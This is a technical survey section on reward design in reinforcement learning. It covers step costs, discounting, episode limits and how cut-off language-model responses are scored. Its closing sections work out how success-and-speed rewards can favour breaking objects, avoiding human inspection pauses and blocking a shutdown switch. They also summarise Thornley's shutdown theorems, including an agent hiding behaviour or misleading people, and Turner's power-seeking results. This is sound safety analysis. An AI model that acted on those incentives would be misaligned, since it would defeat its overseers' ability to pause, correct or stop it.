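By the early 2020s, most robotics researchers avoided rewards of −1 per step because they expected them to be hard to learn from. Vasan and colleagues tested that belief in 2024 on the simulated two-joint arm described earlier, with a large target and a small one. They trained it under three rewards:

- A *guiding reward* subtracted the distance between fingertip and target on every step and paid 1 on each step inside the target.
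- The benchmark's own *contact reward* paid 1 on each step inside the target.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped moving, which ended the episode.

Episodes under the first two rewards always lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers used one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, with the same settings throughout, and did 30 runs for each reward.

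The arm learned fastest from the guiding reward. Learning from the minimum-time reward was slower and varied more between runs, but it produced better policies. They reached the large target about three times as fast as the policies trained on the guiding reward and the small one about twice as fast, and then stayed inside it longer. Even when the researchers scored the policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched the others for the large target and beat them for the small one.

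The experiment supports ending the episode at the goal and leaving out the hints, but it does not isolate the effect of the step cost or show whether a step cost is better than a discount. Only the minimum-time version required the arm to stop at the target, and the policies trained on the other two rewards had trouble stopping there. All the training also used γ = 0.99. As the formula above shows, −1 per step then ranks successful routes just as a discounted reward of 1 would, and the researchers did not train an arm on that discounted reward.

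They then looked for a way to tell in advance whether a minimum-time task could be learned. Before training, they counted how often random movement reached the goal in 20,000 steps, both in the two arm tasks and in a task where a robot swings a ball into a cup. They varied the count by changing the time limit on each try. Learning went better when there were more of these early successes, and the researchers settled on 10 per 20,000 steps as enough. At that rate, a memory of the last 100,000 steps holds about 50 successes, and roughly one in eight training batches of 256 steps includes a success.

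They applied the threshold to four robots that learned from camera images:

| Robot | Goal | Hits per 20,000 random steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 13.0 with 6-second tries | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 |
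| Vector mobile robot | Face its charger at close range | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks from scratch in five runs each, with between one and four and a half hours of robot experience per run. Minimum-time policies had a smaller advantage in final quality than in simulation. On the two arms, they were only marginally faster than policies trained on a guiding reward, although they again stayed on target longer. Each robot task's time limit put it above the 10-hit threshold, so most of the evidence about what happens below that threshold comes from the simulations.

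No later study appears to have tested the 10-hit threshold on new tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) trained a similar simulated arm with a reward of −1 per step and a small extra penalty for large movements. It found that learning sped up when the update formula accounted for how the policy affects episode length, but it did not examine early hits.

*Event2Reward* (October 2026) compared sparse and guiding rewards by training simulated robots on four suites of handling tasks. On one suite, a sparse success reward brought the average success rate to 50% after about 107,000 steps, while two learned guiding rewards took 126,000 and 162,000. The faster of those two reached 60% before the sparse reward did. On the other three suites, the sparse reward never reached 50% within the training budget. These results fit the idea that sparse rewards work when the system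 reaches the goal often enough, though the study did not measure how often the robots reached it early in training.

*CriticHack* (2026) found a drawback of guiding rewards on a real robot that had to open a middle drawer. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 37.5% of trials after training on a learned visual reward, compared with 17.5% after training on a reward for completion. Forty trials per policy were too few to establish the difference, but a larger replication in the same study confirmed it.

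### Skiing and the discounted penalty

A discount shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so a system that expects a penalty at the end of an episode can gain by delaying it. The best-known case is *Skiing*, one of 57 Atari games long used as a standard test, in which the player skis downhill through gates as fast as possible. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) describes the game's reward as a small penalty on every step for elapsed time and, only at the finish, a five-second penalty for each missed gate. An episode lasts about 500 steps under near-optimal play, 1,300 under random play, and 4,500 if the player slows down significantly.

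At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight, so the system has almost no reason to steer through the first gate. Delay shrinks the penalty further. Let each step cost 1, let the final penalty be P after T steps, and write h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The discounted total cost is

(1 − γ^T)h + Pγ^T = h + (P − h)γ^T.

If P is larger than h, the total falls as T grows, so the best policy is to delay finishing. The game usually runs at about 15 steps a second, so the penalty for each missed gate is equivalent to 75 steps. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so delaying is the better policy once the player has missed two gates.

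Wang and Ueda argue that γ has to be at least about 1 − 1/500 to cover the length of a good run, but that this may still be too low, because the system then tends to take longer and the longer episodes require a higher γ. A random player's score of −17,098 (in hundredths of a second) implies about 17 missed gates, equivalent to about 1,275 steps. By the formula, an untrained system gains by slowing down because 1,275 steps is more than the horizon of 500. Wang and Ueda chose a γ of about 1 − 1/5,000, and at a horizon of 5,000 steps the system no longer gains by slowing down.

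*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It learned 32 policies at once, each with its own level of exploration and its own discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999. Before every episode, a selection program picked one of them, favouring those that had recently earned high undiscounted scores. On *Skiing*, it soon chose a high discount factor. *Agent57* passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute to the noisier returns that come with a high discount factor. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that Agent57's best run took 43.5 billion steps. An older algorithm, R2D2, also beat the human score on *Skiing* with the discount factor fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable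 across the full set of games.

Wang and Ueda made the high discount factor workable by changing the learning algorithm. The standard deep Q-network, DQN, trains its value estimates towards targets computed from an earlier copy of the network, and its errors can grow each time it updates the copy. Their version, C-DQN, prevents this by training on the larger of two error measures. It averaged −3,697 on *Skiing*, against −4,203 for *Agent57* and −4,337 for the human benchmark, with less than 0.1% of *Agent57*'s computation. The comparison favours C-DQN, because Wang and Ueda tuned γ for this game, while *Agent57* had to find a good value itself. Plain DQN scored −29,751 with the same γ, worse than random play, so the game required both a high enough γ and an algorithm that remained stable with it.

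### Rewards that favour surviving or ending early

A designer can also introduce a time penalty unintentionally. Adding the same constant to the reward on every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But if the policy can affect the length, a positive constant gives it an incentive to continue, and a negative one gives it an incentive to stop.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the training program turns D into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either formula, the program gave a reward of 0 after the episode ended, usually without the designer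 realizing this was a choice.

Their example has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. A learner can instead go back from the second position to the first and repeat the expert's route. With the first formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the expert's first move, 0.477 for the final one and nearly 0 for the move back. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the learner does better by looping. With these rewards, the direct route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

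*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first problem *survival bias* and uses *termination bias* for the opposite problem, which arises when rewards are always negative. A reward formula that allows both positive and negative values can still cause termination bias. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps and gives most of them negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners then often end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

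The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On a simulated one-legged hopper, where staying upright is most of the task, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward rewards it for not falling. The same formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. The arm learned the task once the researchers treated the end of the episode as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. The 2020 paper found that this fix slowed learning in its tests and could struggle when an episode can end in several ways, only some of them successful.

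Exploration bonuses can have the same effect. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe a room in which picking up a coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent also gets a large enough bonus for visiting new places, the best policy is to avoid the coin and explore the room.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how an attempt can end. If it can end in failure, or if the system can end it voluntarily, it is better to give 1 for success and 0 for failure and use a discount to reward speed, because failing early then never scores better than trying. This applies to robots that can crash, games that can be lost, and language models, which can end a response at any token.

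If reaching the goal is the only way an episode can end, a reward of −1 per step with γ = 1 is simpler than a discount. It counts every step equally and doesn't favour policies with more variable arrival times. The untrained policy should reach the goal at least about 10 times in 20,000 steps. If it doesn't, the goal can be made easier to reach and then tightened as training proceeds, as Vasan and colleagues did in a demonstration with their two robot arms.

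A designer who wants to penalize the resources used in failed attempts can combine a goal reward of 1 with a step cost c. With a limit of H steps, c × H has to stay below the lowest success probability at which an attempt is still worth making. For a limit of 200 steps and a probability of 5%, c has to be below 0.00025. At that value, saving 100 steps is worth only 2.5 percentage points of success, and stronger time pressure means the system will give up on harder cases.

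A penalty given at the end of an episode needs a separate check. With a discount and no step cost, the agent always gains by postponing the penalty. If there is also a step cost, the agent gains by postponing only when the penalty exceeds the total cost of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The designer can raise γ until postponing no longer helps, or penalize each mistake when it happens.

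## Setting the episode limit and scoring runs that hit it

With an episode limit of H steps, every success within the limit earns the same reward. Taking extra steps therefore doesn't lower a policy's expected reward, but only if the policy is certain to finish in time.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which it cannot. A car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one slot with a probability of 50%, or overtake, which moves it forward with a probability of 80% but causes a crash with a probability of 10%. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. If the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases, two fixed policies have these chances of success:

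| Episode limit | Always stay in the queue | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 7% | 34% |
| 18 steps | 59% | 35% |
| 30 steps | 99% | 35% |

Staying in the queue takes 18 steps on average, but with a limit of 18, two attempts in five fail. With a limit of 12, training would favour a policy that crashes most of the time. A designer who wants the safe policy has to set the limit high enough for slow attempts to finish.

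### When the policy needs to know the time left

The best driver uses both actions. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, it is better to wait and then overtake if that fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. The right action depends on the number of steps left, so the state has to include that number. When Pardo and colleagues gave it to a PPO agent as an extra input, the agent learned to adjust its risks to the remaining time and distance. Without it, agents learned fixed mixtures of the two actions, which differed from one training run to the next.

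Leaving out the time also distorts value estimates. Q-learning, PPO and similar algorithms move the estimate for one state towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. When the limit is part of the task, the target is

- r, if the episode has ended for any reason;
- r + γV(next state, steps left), otherwise.

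Suppose the dock robot moves from X to Y, which is 51 steps from the dock on a clear route, and γ is 0.99. With 100 steps left, Y has a value of 0.99^51, or about 0.60, so the target for X is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. If the move uses up the last step, the target is 0. Both targets are right, because X with plenty of time left and X with one step left are different states. An algorithm that doesn't receive the time left uses both targets to update a single estimate. If one visit in five comes on the last step and the rest leave plenty of time, that estimate settles near 0.47, which is wrong for both states.

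In a small grid world, such errors led an agent to move toward goals it could not reach. Episodes lasted three steps, each move carried a penalty of 1, and the two goals gave rewards of 50 and 20. The formula that Pardo and colleagues derive for an agent without time information gives a value of about 12 to a cell four moves from the larger goal, although the agent has only three moves. The agent therefore moved toward the goal and took the penalty at every step, while an agent with time information stayed where it was.

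In further tests on 19 simulated control tasks, giving PPO the remaining time as an input made training more stable and improved the results, especially at γ = 1, where ordinary PPO often failed badly. With this input, a one-legged hopper that had 300 steps to travel as far as possible learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Leaving out the time does less harm if attempts rarely hit the limit, if the discount is strong, or if the observations already contain clues to the time.

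### When a time-out is only an interruption

Often the limit exists only for training. Restarting a robot every few hundred steps exposes it to more varied situations, but the finished robot can take as long as it needs. A time-out is then no evidence that the robot would have failed, and Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping as on any other step. The target becomes

- r, if the robot docks or breaks down;
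- r + γV(next state), otherwise, including at a time-out.

If the robot moves from X to Y just as time runs out, counting the time-out as a failure gives X a target of 0. Treating it as an interruption gives X a target of 0.59, because Y is still 51 steps from the dock. With the second method, the estimates don't depend on the limit, so the policy doesn't need to know the time left.

A hopper that bootstrapped at time-outs trained in episodes of 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, agents earned a reward of 1 each time they pushed a cube to a target. They trained in episodes of 50 steps and were tested over 1,000. Agents that bootstrapped at time-outs performed far better than ordinary PPO.

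Bootstrapping at time-outs also helps algorithms that learn from stored experience. Time-outs become rarer as a policy improves, so old records contain many that the current policy would avoid. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, treating time-outs as endings made learning slow sharply as the store grew. With bootstrapping, the size of the store made almost no difference.

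Treating time-outs as interruptions removes the limit from the objective, so any time pressure has to come from a discount or a per-step penalty. With a reward of −1 per step, treating a time-out as an ending is a serious mistake because it gives the robot's last position a value of 0, the same as the goal.

Anyone using existing code should check how it handles true endings and time-outs. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for these calculations, sets the next-state value to zero at a true ending but requires the calling program to supply the value at a time-out.

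### Three ways to score a cut-off response

Many language-model training methods have no value estimate to use at a time-out. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Without a value estimate, the designer has to decide how to score a response that reaches the limit without an answer.

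*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested three treatments. The simplest counts the response as wrong. The second, *overlong filtering* or *masking*, leaves it out of the update. The third adds a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. In *DAPO*, this penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and increases in a straight line to 1 at the limit of 20,480. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, which gives these rewards:

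| Response | Count as wrong | Leave out | Penalize gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens | −1 | no update | −2 |

The argument for masking is that a cut-off response may contain sound reasoning that needed more room. When *DAPO* added masking to plain GRPO, the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest often used to test models, rose from 30% to 36%. Adding the gradual penalty later raised the score from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added each technique on top of the previous ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

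Later studies differ on whether masking helps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, calls the results mixed. Cursor saw no benefit in its own small-scale tests and decided not to mask.

Much of the disagreement comes from how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking cut-off responses with giving them a negative reward at four successive limits. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of responses hit the limit at the start of training, and masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it hurt performance, and the model trained with masking scored 62.3% on AIME 2025 and 45.1% on a coding test, against 63.5% and 48.0% without it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Many of the responses cut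 off at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves or failing to stop, while more of those cut off at 8,000 were still reasoning normally. Loosening the limit therefore changes the penalty from mostly noise to a mostly accurate signal of a bad response.

That explanation doesn't cover every result. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, found no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens. *Part I* also found that masking reduced the share of repetitive text among cut-off responses, so a penalty isn't always the best way to reduce repetition.

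Masking also gives a model an incentive to keep writing until the limit on hard problems, because a wrong answer gets a negative advantage while a response that never reaches an answer gets no update. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, trained models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens and found that masking made responses lengthen rapidly. The gradual penalty did about as well as counting cut-off responses as wrong, so they chose to count them as wrong, which is simpler. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the treatments on a number puzzle, using a three-billion-parameter model. Masking gave the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, and neither was effective.

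If the limit is there only to save computing time, and the cut-off responses contain sound reasoning, the designer should raise the limit or, if that takes too much computing time, mask those responses. If the limit is there to shorten responses, or most cut-off responses are repetitive, counting them as wrong makes more sense. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a limit of 12,000 tokens without masking in one stage of training to encourage shorter responses.

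### Starting tight and raising the limit

A limit that would be too tight for the finished model can still be useful early in training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered over one to two thousand steps as the model learned to shorten its reasoning. After the limit rose to 16,000, average length increased from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

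*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* tested whether the first stage was necessary. That stage lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then reached 56.7% at the 16,000-token limit. A model that skipped the first stage stopped improving at 51.8%. Extending the first stage from 1,200 to 2,300 steps didn't improve results in the second, so there was no need to wait for accuracy to recover fully.

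The final limit matters too. Du and colleagues trained the same model with four limits. The model scored 70.9% on AIME 2025 before training. After training, it scored 73.5% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 79.9% with 64,000, 81.6% with 96,000 and 82.8% with 128,000. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 added 6.4 points, and doubling it again added 2.9.

### Truncation as the only length penalty

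A designer can also keep the limit tight to the end and use it to make the model concise. Researchers had usually found that this lowered accuracy, and many turned to more elaborate length penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the training algorithm was mostly to blame. They trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt and gave a reward of 0 to any response over 4,000 tokens. They identified three causes of lost accuracy and a remedy for each:

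- **Noisy advantages.** Cutting off many responses makes rewards vary more within a group, which biases GRPO's advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's own, improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at the same length.
- **Lost variety.** GRPO caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, and tokens that hit the cap drop out of the update. These were only about 1% of all tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The researchers raised the cap.
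- **Groups with equal rewards.** At the start, nearly half of the prompts had 16 responses that all scored 0, mostly because all of them were too long. Later, nearly 40% had 16 correct responses. The researchers discarded both kinds and sampled new prompts until the batch was full.

Without the third remedy, average response length settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000, because easy prompts with short answers dominated training. With it, responses shortened quickly, then grew again as the model learned to solve harder problems within the limit.

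| Model | Average tokens, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Nemotron-8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 66.4% → 63.5% |

The token counts are averages over five mathematics tests. Both DeepSeek models also improved on the other four. Nemotron-8B, a stronger model trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, lost accuracy on two of the five. Liu and colleagues attribute this to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplying them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 with an average length of 3,237 tokens.

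The AIME scores average 16 responses per problem, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points for such an average on this test. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the scores don't firmly establish that the 7B model's accuracy held steady or that Nemotron-8B's fell. The reduction in length is far too large to be noise.

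Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with several other length penalties and the same three remedies. Each penalty traded accuracy against length differently, and none did better than the rest on both. Training with truncation was also faster, because generation stops at the limit. They then tried lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens for prompts the model already answered reliably. This cut the 7B model's average length by another 10%, but its AIME score fell to 53.9%.

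### How much shortening comes from the limit

Many methods credited with shortening a model's reasoning combine a length penalty with a training limit of about 4,000 tokens, although the original model trained with 16,000 to 24,000. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, separated the two. They took a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had trained with limits rising to 24,000 tokens, and trained it further with plain GRPO, a 4,000-token limit and no reward for brevity. They compared it with three published methods that reward brevity, starting from the same model and using the same limit:

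| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,118 | 52.4% |
| Plain GRPO, 4,000-token limit | 3,775 | 53.6% |
| LAPO | 4,127 | 53.3% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,004 | 53.4% |
| L1-Max | 1,828 | 48.0% |

The limit alone shortened responses more than two of the three dedicated methods did, without lowering average accuracy. The third, L1-Max, shortened them much further but lost more than 4 points of average accuracy. A study that compares a length penalty only with the original model therefore can't show how much the penalty contributed. It needs a control run with the same limit and no penalty.

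However, the plain GRPO run's accuracy fluctuated and declined later in training. The table shows its best checkpoint, which Wang and colleagues selected using AIME 2024, one of the five tests. On three tests of general reasoning, its average accuracy was 0.9 points below the original model's. To investigate, they cut the original model's responses from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 and ran the verifier again. About 29% of the previously correct responses now failed. Most of these had lost only the final answer or the last few steps.

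The remedy does not penalize the model's most confident steps in a failed response, and gives no credit to its least confident steps in a correct one. This raised average accuracy to 54.5% with 3,407 tokens. These results all come from one small model and one limit, but they fit the finding in *DLER* that truncation can match more elaborate penalties.

### Signs of a badly set limit

Designers can also run the re-verification test before training. They let the starting model respond under a generous limit, cut its correct responses at the proposed limit, and count how many still pass. If many fail, the proposed limit will penalize sound reasoning from the first update.

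During training, the share of cut-off responses alone is a poor guide to whether groups provide a useful signal. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) recommends logging the share of groups in which the accuracy rewards differ. If the limit cuts off every response before its only answer, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The paper's method puts several problems in each prompt and gives credit for answers completed before the cutoff, so a group can provide a useful signal even if none of its responses finishes.

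Several other patterns suggest a particular problem:

- **Average length settles far below the limit while hard prompts still fail.** Easy prompts are probably dominating the updates, as in the weaker version of *DLER*. Changing the mix of prompts is likely to help more than raising the limit.
- **Most cut-off responses repeat themselves.** Raising the limit would mainly produce more repetition.
- **Accuracy rises when the trained model has more room at test time.** The training limit was still holding some answers back. Doubling the allowance from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised the unmasked *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* model's score on AIME 2024 from 71.4% to 73.0%, a modest gain for twice the maximum length.
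- **A robot performs well up to the training limit and fails soon after it.** The training code is probably treating time-outs as true endings. The hopper that threw itself forward at step 300 would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

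## Checking the incentives for damage, preparation and avoiding pauses

A reward for success and speed leaves out everything else that happens on the way to the goal. Before training, a designer can calculate how strongly such a reward favours breaking things, skipping preparation, and avoiding pauses in which a person could step in. These calculations compare scores, so they show which behaviour training would favour if the system tried it, but not what any system has done. They use the break-even rule for slow and fast routes: a route that takes k extra steps scores higher only if γ^k exceeds the faster route's success probability divided by the slower route's.

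### Damage

Suppose the dock robot can reach its dock in 50 steps by knocking over a vase, or in 60 steps by going around it, and both routes always succeed. At γ = 0.99 the returns are 0.605 and 0.547, so breaking the vase gains 0.058. If the designer subtracts 0.05 from the return for a broken vase, that route still returns 0.008 more. The penalty must exceed the 0.058 gain to make going around the better choice.

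If the program subtracts the penalty on the step when the vase falls, the discount shrinks the penalty too. At step 25 a penalty keeps 78% of its weight, so it would have to exceed 0.074.

At γ = 1, the two routes tie if they are equally likely to succeed, and any penalty for damage, however small, then favours the harmless one. But if pushing past the vase succeeds 95% of the time and going around it 90%, the destructive route's expected return is 0.05 higher, even without time pressure.

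A penalty of 1 on the step when the damage happens is always large enough to cancel the reward for a later success. It can also teach the robot to stay where it is, because when γ is near 1 and some damage is accidental, an attempt is worth making only if success is more likely than damage. The penalty covers only the kinds of damage that the simulator detects.

### Preparation

Preparation includes checking the battery, testing a program before submitting it and making a backup. Suppose it raises the chance of success from 90% to 99% but takes k extra steps. It then increases the expected discounted reward only if γ^k is above 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909, which allows at most 9 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and 95 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, any number of extra steps is worthwhile if the attempt still finishes within the limit.

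The incentive to remove failures is weakest for the last few. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures in ten, just as going from 90% to 99% does, but the ratio of success probabilities is now 0.991. This improvement is worth less than one extra step at γ = 0.99 and 9 extra steps at γ = 0.999. A designer who cares about rare failures should therefore do this calculation with the success rate expected at the end of training.

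### Pauses and permanent stops

Suppose a person can halt the robot for 50 steps to inspect it before it continues. At γ = 0.99, the pause multiplies the value of the attempt by 0.605, so a policy that avoids the pause scores higher even if it loses as much as 39% of its success probability by doing so. For example, if the robot succeeds 90% of the time after a pause, a policy that avoids the inspection and succeeds only 55% of the time still scores higher.

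When a person pauses a controller, the pause can last many time steps. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute pause lasts 600 steps, and discounting at γ = 0.99 leaves about 0.2% of the value.

At γ = 1, a pause doesn't reduce the return if the robot still reaches the goal within the step limit. If the limit is 200 steps and the route takes 150, the robot can pause for up to 50 steps before it misses the reward.

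A permanent stop before the goal gives a return of 0 at every γ, so any alternative with some chance of success scores higher. The discount determines how much time a policy would spend preventing the stop. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives, and the robot can remove this chance by spending k steps blocking the switch. Blocking gives a higher expected return when γ^k exceeds 0.8.

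| Incentive | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the vase to arrive in 50 steps instead of 60 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Most steps worth spending to raise success from 90% to 99% | 9 | 95 | any number within the limit |
| Share of success probability worth giving up to avoid a 50-step pause | 39% | 4.9% | none, if the attempt still fits within the limit |
| Most steps worth spending to remove a 20% chance of a permanent stop | 22 | 223 | any number within the limit |

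A per-step penalty can reverse the incentive to avoid pauses. When the total penalty for the remaining steps would exceed the expected reward, a policy can increase its return by getting someone to switch it off, just as it can by failing early.

### Patience and shutdown

The last row of the table is a simple case of a more general result. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the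 other. The third concerns patience.

A patient agent accepts less now for the sake of more later. In the journal version of *The shutdown problem*, Thornley defines a perfectly patient agent as one that doesn't discount at all, so that rearranging the same amounts of success over time makes no difference to it. The theorem needs much less than that. It requires only that the agent would make some such trades, together with four conditions on its preferences:

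- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- For any two prospects, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent, with no pairs that it cannot rank.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The proof compares a history in which the agent keeps running with one in which the button stops it. Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. Because it is patient, it likes a third history even better, in which it gives up something early and gains more later. By transitivity, it prefers this third history to the one with the shutdown and no sacrifice, so it would accept an early loss to avoid a later shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, a similar argument shows that it would accept an early loss to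 bring the shutdown about. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A more patient agent would accept a larger loss.

Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. But then it also prefers finding none at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and being shut down, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent that values the discounted sum of the facts it finds has this preference whenever γ is above 0.495. A discount strong enough to remove the preference would make the agent nearly useless for work that takes many steps.

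Thornley calls training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward a promising idea. He cautions that each reduction in patience also makes the agent less useful, while any patience that remains makes it willing to give up some reward to interfere with the button. The approach works only if interfering always requires giving up more reward than the agent would accept losing. In the table's example, a discount factor of 0.99 is enough to prevent interference if blocking the switch takes 30 steps, but not if it takes 10.

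Training could also penalize interference directly, as with the vase. Thornley gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, which would leave it free to hide its behaviour, mislead people or get another agent to block the button. Its aversion to interference may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity after deployment.

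An agent that maximised expected discounted return would meet the four conditions, because it would rank everything by a single number. However, Thornley models the preferences of an already trained agent, and his framework contains no training reward. Applying the theorem to a choice of γ therefore also requires assuming that training with a high γ produces a patient agent.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much the theorems show about catastrophic risk. The first theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button, and Thorstad notes that some natural solutions reject this assumption. He also distinguishes unconditional preferences from those that depend on a request. For example, a dog may want to eat what it has found on a walk and still drop it when its owner asks. The theorems don't settle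 whether training can produce a similar response to shutdown requests.

### Keeping options open

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead start from an environment and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions it could have. By their definition, most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

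Suppose a robot can switch itself off or enter a hall, from which it can go to any of three rooms and stay there. The off state and the rooms give different rewards per step, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. If all ways of reassigning the rewards among the states are equally likely, the off state has the highest reward in a quarter of them, and staying on is better in the other three quarters. At γ = 0 only the next state's reward counts, so the robot chooses between the off state and the hall, and each is better in half of the cases.

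Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best return obtainable from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, and the average runs over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Their main results depend on the discount factor:

- **At any γ from 0 to 1**, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, most reward functions favour the action with more options. Few environments are symmetrical enough to meet this condition exactly.
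- **At γ = 1**, a looser condition is enough, and it covers many more environments. Most reward functions then favour avoiding any particular end state, including shutdown.
- **Just below γ = 1**, an action that leads to strictly more power than another at γ = 1 still does so. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the same continuity holds for which action is optimal.

The discount also affects which kind of flexibility counts as power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers both extremes. At γ = 0, when rewards are independent and moves are deterministic, the most power-seeking actions are those that lead to states with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, staying put is as power-seeking as any other action, because the agent can still go anywhere later and loses nothing by waiting.

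These results may not carry over directly to tasks with a goal-reached reward. In the paper, γ = 1 means maximising the average reward per step over an endless future. A single reward of 1 adds nothing to that average, but it is the whole return in an undiscounted episode. The results also assume a finite, fully observed environment and an exactly optimal policy.

Turner and colleagues suggest that, for most rewards, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. This tendency may not hold for a particular reward. The dock robot's reward is an exception, since it gives the same 1 whether the vase is whole or broken, and favours breaking it at γ = 0.99.

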